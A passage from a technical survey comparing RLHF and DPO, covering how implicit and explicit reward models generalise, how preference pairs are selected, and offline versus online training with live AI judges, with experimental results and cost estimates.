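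## How each method generalises beyond the pairs that were judged

A preference dataset covers a tiny share of the responses a policy could write, so both methods have to extend the judge's preferences to responses the judge never saw. DPO's implicit reward can score any response, as a reward model can, so researchers can test the two on the same unseen pairs.

### Accuracy with the same model, labels and loss

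*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary, explicit reward models, which have a linear head, with DPO's implicit reward. Both kinds started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so they differed only in how the score is computed.

The researchers trained six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. They measured accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on pairs about mathematics and code from other datasets. They then repeated the experiment, training on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, instead.

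| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

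The test sets differ in difficulty, so scores within a row are easier to compare than scores from different rows. The explicit model scored more than ten points higher than the implicit reward on held-out chat pairs. The largest gap was in mathematics, on pairs from another benchmark. Both models ranked about 97% of the held-out mathematics pairs correctly, but the implicit reward fell almost to chance on the other benchmark's pairs.

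The implicit reward did worse in some tests, but when models trained on chat ranked answers about mathematics and code, it was ten points more accurate than the explicit model. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage, and they leave open whether the implicit reward consistently does better under some kinds of change.

The explicit model also scored the two responses in a pair further apart in all six tests, after the researchers rescaled the scores to a common spread. This should help reinforcement learning, which makes slow progress when rewards are close together.

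### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the last layer of the network. Their analysis assumes that training changes only this layer and leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. After one gradient step on a labelled pair, the explicit model's score for some other response $\bar{y}$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

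Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability the reward model gives to the wrong answer, and each $h$ is the embedding of a prompt with its complete response. A new response's score rises if its embedding is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Pretrained models tend to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so a preference for one answer can extend to another that shares none of its words.

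The implicit reward, by contrast, is a sum over tokens, and each token has its own weights in the last layer. Suppose a policy answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 10%, and gives every other token a negligible probability. The judge prefers "Yes" to "No". A small training step raises the score of "Yes" by an amount $\delta$ and lowers the score of "No" by the same amount. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, but the probabilities must still sum to one, so the log probabilities change as follows:

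| Token | In the labelled pair? | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen | +0.6δ |
| No | Rejected | −1.4δ |
| Sure | No | −0.4δ |
| Never | No | −0.4δ |

"Sure" loses implicit reward although it means much the same as "Yes". It also loses exactly as much as "Never", so training has taught the implicit reward nothing about which of the two is better. (In the earlier example of "No" and "Never", the embedding moved and the weights stayed fixed. Here the reverse is true.)

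A theorem generalises this example. If all responses are one token long and the embeddings are fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50%, however long training continues. The explicit model eventually correctly ranks every pair that the best linear separator of the training embeddings does. This may be all the pairs or very few, depending on how well the pretrained embeddings reflect the quality the judge cares about.

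With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Each token $a$ in the new response interacts with each token $b$ in the chosen one, with a coefficient of

$$\rho(a, b) = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_{v} p_a(v)\, p_b(v)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the policy's next-token distributions at the places where $a$ and $b$ occur, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The new response gains reward from this interaction if the coefficient is positive and the two preceding texts have similar embeddings. In the example above, "Yes" paired with itself gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, while "Sure" paired with "Yes" gives −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Two different words that could each have stood in the other's place therefore tend to have a negative coefficient. A paraphrase contains many such words, so training can lower the implicit reward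 of a paraphrase of the chosen response. The signs are reversed for the rejected response, whose paraphrases can gain.

The researchers then trained all the parameters of four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models almost always preferred the paraphrases that disagreed, as the negative coefficients would suggest.

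Eight fixed responses make an extremely narrow training set, and the results on UltraFeedback are less clear. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit model's score there by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, so the explicit model's lead shrank. Razin and colleagues argue that the responses in the ordinary held-out test already resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That would explain why the implicit reward scored low even before paraphrasing and translation. The collapse on the second mathematics benchmark is stronger evidence for their account.

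They also found that the gap remained when they trained explicit reward models on the embeddings at every token, which tested whether the implicit reward might be misled by the embeddings of unfinished text. It remained, too, when they removed the reference model, whose log probability the implicit reward subtracts. A third type of reward model, which asks a language model whether the response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, was about as robust to rewording as the explicit kind. Token probabilities can therefore make a robust reward if they are the probabilities of a verdict on the response rather than of its words.

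### Whether judging is simpler than generating

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer a different explanation for RLHF's advantage. They start by asking why training through a reward model often produces better policies than DPO on the same labels, when it can lose information about the judge's preferences but cannot add any. The reward model learns about those preferences only from the labels, and sampling new responses adds no further judgements.

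They answer that judging a response is often simpler than generating a good one. In their example of a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that good routes reach the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point. Shi and colleagues' sample-size theory, described above, rests on a similar idea.

Neural networks seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. If so, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward model, and the second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result as RLHF if it were restricted to the same small set of policies, provided that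 the policy class contains them. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction except to train a reward model first.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the results. They trained one set of policies directly on the human-labelled pairs. For the other set, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the current policy, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in the version submitted to ICLR 2026, gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

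| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model, from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

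The last two rows use no additional human labels, but they do use new summaries, so the gain might come from the extra data and not from the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts from which the policy generated summaries, which raised the win rates by only about half a point. It also replaced the varied human-labelled data with pairs from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy, from 56.8% to 65.2%, so the advantage did not depend on the variety of the original data.

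They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and that larger ones did no better. Making the policy larger did help. These results support the premise that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

If the premise explains the gap, the gap should close on tasks where judging is no simpler than generating. The researchers made two such tasks. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with a reward model raised it by 1.3 points to 23.2%. For full summaries from a model of the same size, the gain was 9.6 points.

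In the other task, the labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one that the model is not given. A reward model could predict this score perfectly only if it had the human-written summary, and a policy that had it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354. A further round with the reward model gave 0.352, while a second pass of ordinary DPO instead gave 0.358.

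The ROUGE-L result fits the wording explanation equally well. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a reward model that generalises by meaning should have no advantage on it. The two-word result is harder to explain that way, because Razin's theorem applies even to one-token responses. However, very short summaries may reuse the same few words, which would leave fewer unfamiliar words for the implicit reward to score. In this test, GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, labelled them and evaluated the results, so the outcome depends heavily on one model's preferences.

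The theory also predicts that DPO will catch up once there are enough labels to determine the best policy directly. In the 2025 version of the paper, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the training data grew to the full dataset. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the dataset is still far too small for summarisation. That is possible, but it means this experiment did not test the prediction.

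### An accurate implicit reward that cannot generate

The two accounts conflict over why the implicit reward is less accurate. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that explicit reward models of both sizes gave held-out human labels a higher likelihood than implicit ones did (0.593 against 0.526 for the smaller size). Likelihood partly reflects how far apart the scores are, and a low beta keeps DPO's scores close together. But the explicit models also picked better summaries in best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. The researchers attribute this to the implicit reward's double role as reward and policy. They argue that to fit the labels, it has to learn something as complex as a policy that can write good responses.

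Razin and colleagues tested this claim on a task where finding a correct answer is much harder than checking one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large network. They created 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, each with a network of ten points, a chosen response that gave a valid cycle and a rejected one that did not. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B.

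The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability, and a response can become several times as likely and still be very rare. The proof multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, but the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

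Suppose a network of ten points has only one Hamiltonian cycle and the reference model lists the points in random order. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders, 20 trace the cycle (ten starting points and two directions), so the model finds it about once in 181,000 attempts. If correct answers lead by 0.01 in implicit reward, every pair is ranked correctly. But with beta at 0.01, as in the experiment, that lead multiplies the probability of a correct answer by at most 2.7, so the policy still needs about 67,000 attempts to find the cycle.

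The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must be inaccurate whenever good responses are hard to generate, but DPO may still produce worse policies on such tasks. The policy in this experiment judged responses almost perfectly but was useless at generating them, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and generating may explain why policies trained by RLHF and DPO differ. The theorem also covers only what an implicit reward can represent, and doesn't guarantee that training will find an accurate one from a limited number of labels. The experiment shows that training can find one, but only for a single artificial task.

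Swamy's experiments don't rule out the wording explanation, because none of them changed a response's wording while keeping its meaning. Razin's experiments did, but they measured how well the models rank responses, not how well the resulting policies write. Both mechanisms could contribute to RLHF's advantage, and neither set of experiments shows how much each matters.

### Pairs that suit DPO but not a reward model

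Generalisation also depends on which responses the judge compares. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this by having 30 open models answer each UltraFeedback prompt and choosing one pair of answers per prompt in several ways. In most cases, a language model then judged the pair. On each resulting dataset, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and the policy on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat.

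The delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, holds that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than how good either one is. Supervised fine-tuning on a mediocre response teaches a good model to write mediocre ones, but a contrast between a mediocre response and a bad one can still show the model what better writing looks like. Developers can create such pairs cheaply, without a judge, by taking one answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family and labelling the large model's answer as chosen. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs made this way.

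Melikidze and colleagues paired Qwen 3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Responses to judge per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen model over small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Best and worst of all 30 responses | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
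| Two responses at random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four, and one of the others at random (UltraFeedback's method) | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are probably good (DTS) | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

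The Qwen pairs gave the best result for DPO and by far the worst for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. The lack of variety probably hurts because a reward model can fit all the labels by learning to recognise which Qwen model wrote a response, which is of little use for ranking responses from other models. A policy that learns the same distinction will improve by writing more like the larger model.

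InfoMax produced nearly the reverse pattern. It selects the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the labels collected so far. The resulting reward model was about as good as one trained on random pairs, but DPO gained only 0.016, less than half as much as with random pairs. DTS, which looks for the best responses, often compared two strong answers of similar quality, and both the reward model and DPO suffered. Small differences in quality may hurt DPO in particular, given the earlier evidence that pairs of similar responses can cause likelihood displacement.

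The advantage of the Qwen pairs for DPO also depended on the benchmark and the training method. Most of it came from AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the gain was 0.077 with the Qwen pairs and 0.083 with DRTS. When the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, the Qwen pairs did much worse, so labels that suit DPO may not suit even closely related methods.

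DRTS and DeltaUCB, the paper's two new methods, worked well for both DPO and reward modelling. They keep an estimate of each response's quality, with a margin of uncertainty, and select pairs in which the two responses probably differ widely in quality. Because they choose from the responses of all 30 models, the pairs also remain varied. With these methods, DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat DPO on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset.

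Melikidze and colleagues did not use their reward models to train policies, so the last column shows the accuracy of the reward models, not the result of RLHF. The experiments on reward variance showed that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. Still, a developer who plans to use the same labels for both methods has good reason to avoid the Qwen pairs, because training on them produced a much less accurate reward model than training on randomly chosen pairs.

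## Whether the judge sees the model's current outputs

As developers usually run them, RLHF and DPO differ in two ways. RLHF has a separate reward model and trains on responses that the policy writes during training, while standard DPO has no reward model and trains on responses written beforehand. When RLHF performs better, either difference could be the reason. A developer can separate the two, because the DPO loss works on any labelled pair, including one the policy has just written, and reinforcement learning works with scores from any source, including the judge itself.

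In offline training, all the responses and labels exist before training starts. In online training, the current policy writes the responses, and a judge or reward model labels them straight away. In semi-online training, the responses come from a copy of the policy that the developer updates only periodically. Standard RLHF mixes offline and online training, because the reward model learns from offline pairs and then scores online responses. In both standard RLHF and standard DPO, the judge does not see the current policy's outputs.

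### How offline pairs go stale

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two gaps between a preference dataset and the policy. The first exists from the start if other models wrote the dataset's responses. The second opens during training, as the policy changes. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's responses narrows the first gap, but offline DPO cannot close the second. To check that the first gap is real, the researchers used GPT-2 Large to compute the probabilities of its own summaries and of the same kind of summaries from PaLM 2-S, a Google model. The PaLM summaries had much lower probabilities.

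A label on a response that the policy would never write has only an indirect effect on the responses it does write. In the pair about South Africa's president, the rejected answer was "Jacob Zuma". Once the policy has stopped giving that answer, the pair provides no information about whether its new answers are too long or too cautious. DPO's weighting adds to the problem by giving almost no weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Later passes over the data therefore concentrate on the pairs that still look wrong, some of which may have bad labels. When Guo and colleagues trained on summarisation, offline DPO's win rate over the starting model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while the win rate of an online version kept rising.

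A reward model also becomes outdated as the policy changes, because the policy's responses look less and less like those the reward model learned from. Lee and colleagues mention that one solution is to periodically train a new reward model on the latest policy's responses, but they note that this is slow.

### Why offline DPO needs better coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* analyses the problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent those that a trained policy might write. The analysis assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference model. Global coverage holds if there is a constant $C_{\text{global}}$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

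$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{global}}$$

Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, with a smaller constant $C_{\text{local}}$. Suppose each method has learned the true reward with a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ on the reference model's responses. The paper proves that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the following order:

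$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}} \sqrt{\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{local}} \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

Local coverage is enough for RLHF because its policy can't move far from the reference model. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can raise the average score by more than $2R$, so a policy with a larger KL penalty than that would do worse than the reference model. The KL divergence is therefore at most $2R/\beta$, which is 20 for scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1. DPO has no such limit. If the reference model gives some string of nonsense a probability of $10^{-200}$, then $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{200}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

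RLHF's guarantee can be very loose as well. According to the paper, a policy within a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model could still give 10% of its probability to a response that is roughly $e^{200}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. The negative result for DPO is a worst case. A policy can fit the reward well on the reference model's responses and still be arbitrarily bad, but the result doesn't show that gradient descent will end at such a policy.

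The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy generates, so estimating it requires fresh samples. If an RLHF policy begins to favour some odd response, that response soon appears among the samples, and the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. Offline DPO generates no responses during training, so its loss stays the same if its policy begins to favour such a response.

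Good coverage matters less if the policy generalises well. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt has three responses, and the features of the second lie halfway between those of the first and third. The best response is at one end and doesn't appear in the data. If the judge prefers the middle response to the one at the far end, fitting that label shifts probability towards the best response, which gains the most. The policy improves even if both labelled responses become less likely. If quality did not follow the features, the same update would make an unseen bad response more likely.

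### Fresh samples without new labels

The paper's own method, HyPO, isolates one benefit of fresh samples. It runs DPO on the old pairs, but at each step it also samples new responses from the policy to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO uses no reward model or extra judge calls.

On summaries of Reddit posts evaluated by GPT-4, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by about four points, although results varied by more than two points between runs. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO, against 28.4% with DPO.

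HyPO still did worse than PPO had in earlier work on the same summarisation task. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites this as evidence that a missing KL penalty explains only part of offline DPO's deficit. In its own experiments, DPO on fresh pairs beat DPO on old ones with the same regularisation.

### Four ways to label fresh responses

To do more than limit the policy's movement, the developer needs labels or scores for the fresh responses. The number of judge calls depends on where those labels or scores come from. Suppose a developer has 50,000 prompts, goes through them three times and uses one pair of responses per prompt each time. The judge is a language model that compares each pair in both orders to cancel its position bias.

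| Arrangement | Source of feedback on fresh responses | Trained reward model? | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | No | 100,000 |
| Standard RLHF | Reward model | Yes | 100,000 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model | Reward model | Yes | 100,000 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Judge, between rounds | No | 300,000 |
| Online DPO with a live judge | Judge, at every step | No | 300,000 |
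| Direct scoring, one response per prompt | Judge, at every step | No | 150,000 |
| Direct scoring, GRPO with groups of eight | Judge, at every step | No | 1,200,000 |

In the first three rows, the judge finishes labelling before training begins, so further passes over the data require no more judge calls. In the other rows, the number of calls grows with the length of training.

### Iterative DPO

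Iterative DPO repeats the offline procedure in rounds. The current policy answers all the prompts, the judge labels the answers, the developer trains on the new pairs, and the updated policy starts the next round. Because the labelling happens between rounds, the judge can be slow and could in principle be a group of people.

Developers often sample more than two responses per prompt. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest score became the chosen response. Scoring all 16 with the judge would take 2.4 million calls in the example above, so a reward model is more practical.

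Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, used GPT-4 as the judge in every round. They also included GPT-4's answers among the candidates and kept only pairs with a large difference in quality. Their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2. This gain doesn't measure the value of fresh samples alone, because the training data also included a stronger model's answers.

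Their method also uses fresh samples to deal with cyclic preferences, which no fixed score can represent. It defines a response's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy:

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against the policy's own outputs, counting a tie as half a win, C has a win rate of 85%, A 50% and B 15%, so training should favour C. As C becomes more common, B's win rate rises because B beats C. When this win rate is the reward, it changes with the policy, so old comparisons cannot supply it.

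### Online DPO with a live judge

Guo and colleagues put the judge inside the training loop. At each step, the policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch of 128, a language model compares each pair in both orders, and the policy takes one DPO step on the results, after which the pairs are discarded. A run of 12,000 steps, the longest they plotted, takes about three million judge calls. They estimate that a policy's behaviour changes visibly after about 256,000 labelled samples, far more than a single user could supply, so live human judging is rarely practical.

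The policy was PaLM 2-XS, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. On summarisation, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO 64% of the time, preferred offline DPO 8% of the time, and called 29% ties. On helpfulness online DPO won 59% and lost 20%, and on harmlessness it won 60% and lost 4%. Switching to online training helped IPO by a similar amount. In a four-way comparison on summarisation, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties making up the rest. Online DPO produced longer responses, but it scored higher than the other methods even when responses were of similar length.

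These comparisons changed the judge as well as the timing, since offline DPO and RLHF used human labels. To show how much the judge mattered, the table gives online DPO's win rates on summarisation with live judges of different sizes, as evaluated by Gemini Pro. The opponents were the same in every row, and RLAIF always used labels from PaLM 2-L.

| Live judge | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
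|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the smallest judge, online DPO lost to offline DPO on human labels, so fresh responses did not make up for a poor judge on this task. On helpfulness, though, a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, trained with the same judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

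A live judge also makes it easy to change what the policy learns. When the researchers told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the starting model's 3.19. With a reward model, the same change would have required collecting new labels and retraining the reward model.

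### A reward model as the labeller

A reward model can easily label fresh pairs for DPO, as in the summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. This setup shares RLHF's two distinguishing features, an explicit reward model and fresh samples, but uses the DPO loss instead of a policy gradient.

A live judge's labels add new information about its preferences, which the reward model's labels don't. Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by running online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF run as the labeller. This version beat RLAIF, so online DPO made better use of the reward model than reinforcement learning did. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the version that used the live judge.

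Part of the live judge's advantage may come from its size. The researchers followed the procedure of Lee and colleagues, who trained all their reward models from PaLM 2-XS, so the reward model was probably much smaller than the judge.

Small labellers can still be useful. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, to rank a larger policy's responses over three rounds. The paper also reports that D2PO, which trains its own labeller instead, was competitive with online DPO using PairRM.

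### Direct scoring by the judge

Direct RLAIF uses the judge's ratings from 1 to 10 as rewards, but Lee and colleagues don't simply take the number that the judge writes. They read off the probability of each possible score and compute the average:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid x, y)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. The researchers then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging distinguishes responses that would otherwise all have received a 7, which helps because reinforcement learning is slow when rewards are nearly equal.

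A reward model only approximates the judge, so it can misjudge responses that the judge would have scored correctly (distillation error). It can also become stale as the policy changes, because it learned from an early policy's responses. Direct scoring avoids both problems and saves the time spent labelling pairs and training a reward model.

In the main test, PaLM 2-XS was the judge for both direct RLAIF and ordinary RLAIF. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the fine-tuned starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF. When they compared the two methods with each other, they preferred direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. On helpfulness, direct RLAIF beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though that model was also the judge.

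The main reason for the difference is probably staleness, or the switch from choosing between responses to scoring them, rather than distillation error. The reward model trained on PaLM 2-XS's labels agreed with human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs. The judge agreed on only 62.7%, even though its sample included only pairs where the human annotators had been confident. Training on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise, so a reward model may be more accurate than its judge.

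He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, provide some independent support for scoring. They found that a language model's scores agreed with human judgements consistently better than its pairwise choices did. Their method uses live scores to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, and it outperformed both online DPO with a live judge and online RLHF.

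Direct scoring requires a judge call for every response the model generates in training. Ordinary RLAIF on the summarisation dataset needs about 184,000 calls to label 92,000 pairs in both orders. Reinforcement learning then makes eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, so direct scoring at the same settings would take about 935,000 calls, and training would have to wait for them. Developers therefore have a reason to use smaller judges, and Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2-XS for direct scoring to save computation. The larger PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, but a judge of that size is more practical when it labels a dataset once.

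### Reasoning models as live judges

Direct scoring has since spread to tasks where no program can check the answer. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language model grades each response against written criteria. A judge that reasons at length before giving a score uses far more compute per call. If each of those 935,000 calls used 32,000 reasoning tokens, the judge would generate about 30 billion tokens.

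*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a judge with that limit. The policy, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned through GRPO to write plans for alignment research experiments. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reasoned about each plan, wrote a detailed report and gave a score. The researchers treat the performance reached by training directly on these scores as the best achievable in their set-up, but consider this method impractical for training language models.

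Their alternative uses Haiku 4.5 as a cheaper stand-in for the judge, Opus 4.5, and gives it the judge's written feedback on a limited number of samples. They measure how much of the performance gap this closes and how many of the judge's assessments it requires. The method reintroduces a proxy between judge and policy, with the same risk that the proxy will differ from the judge. But the judge still assesses new outputs, and its feedback includes reasons, which a preference label doesn't.

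### How much of the gap fresh samples close

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how fresh the samples were while keeping the source of feedback the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, using a copy of the model to write the responses. They updated this copy after every step, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or not at all. They compared these runs with GRPO, which always used fresh samples.

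For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The starting model generated the responses for offline DPO, so the pairs matched the policy at first and became stale only as training changed it.

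| Training | Steps between updates | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
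| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first three benchmarks test mathematics and the last two test chat, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. Offline DPO trailed GRPO on all five. With fresh samples, DPO beat GRPO on three. It closed 85% of the gap on AMC23, where the remaining difference is well within the margin of error, and 76% on Arena-Hard.

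The samples didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it after every step, which lets a developer generate responses in parallel with training. In chat, an interval of 100 steps made training too unstable. An interval of 10 did nearly as well as fully online training on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard.

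Besides being stale, the offline responses were fewer in number. The chat experiments used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes, and offline DPO reused the same responses on every pass while online DPO received new ones. The researchers limited the harm from this repetition by choosing the best checkpoint on held-out prompts. Still, part of online DPO's lead may come from having more labelled responses, and a larger offline dataset might have reduced it.

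Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, which the researchers made less common by raising epsilon, a stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser. In mathematics, responses could become extremely short unless the researchers also updated the reference model. Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem there. The chosen responses' log probabilities did not fall substantially, and adding a supervised loss to keep them up did not help.

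Lanchantin and colleagues also found that fresh samples mainly improved what the feedback measured. Online DPO on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together gave 57.3% on Math500 and raised the Arena-Hard score to 57.1, higher than the score from training on chat alone.

All the chat runs used the same reward model, so the experiment tests the value of fresh samples, not whether a separate reward model is necessary. It suggests that much of the usual gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning comes from stale data rather than from the DPO loss. But fresh samples can't always close the gap, as Shi and colleagues showed for policies that cannot represent the best solution. An 8-billion-parameter policy may be flexible enough that this limitation matters little on chat and mathematics, though these experiments did not test that directly.

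## Results and costs when both methods use the same labels

The theory doesn't show which method is better, so a developer with a fixed set of labels has to rely on direct comparisons. The most detailed comparison is from 2024 and used models that are now old, so the pattern of its results matters more than the scores.

### PPO and DPO on five datasets

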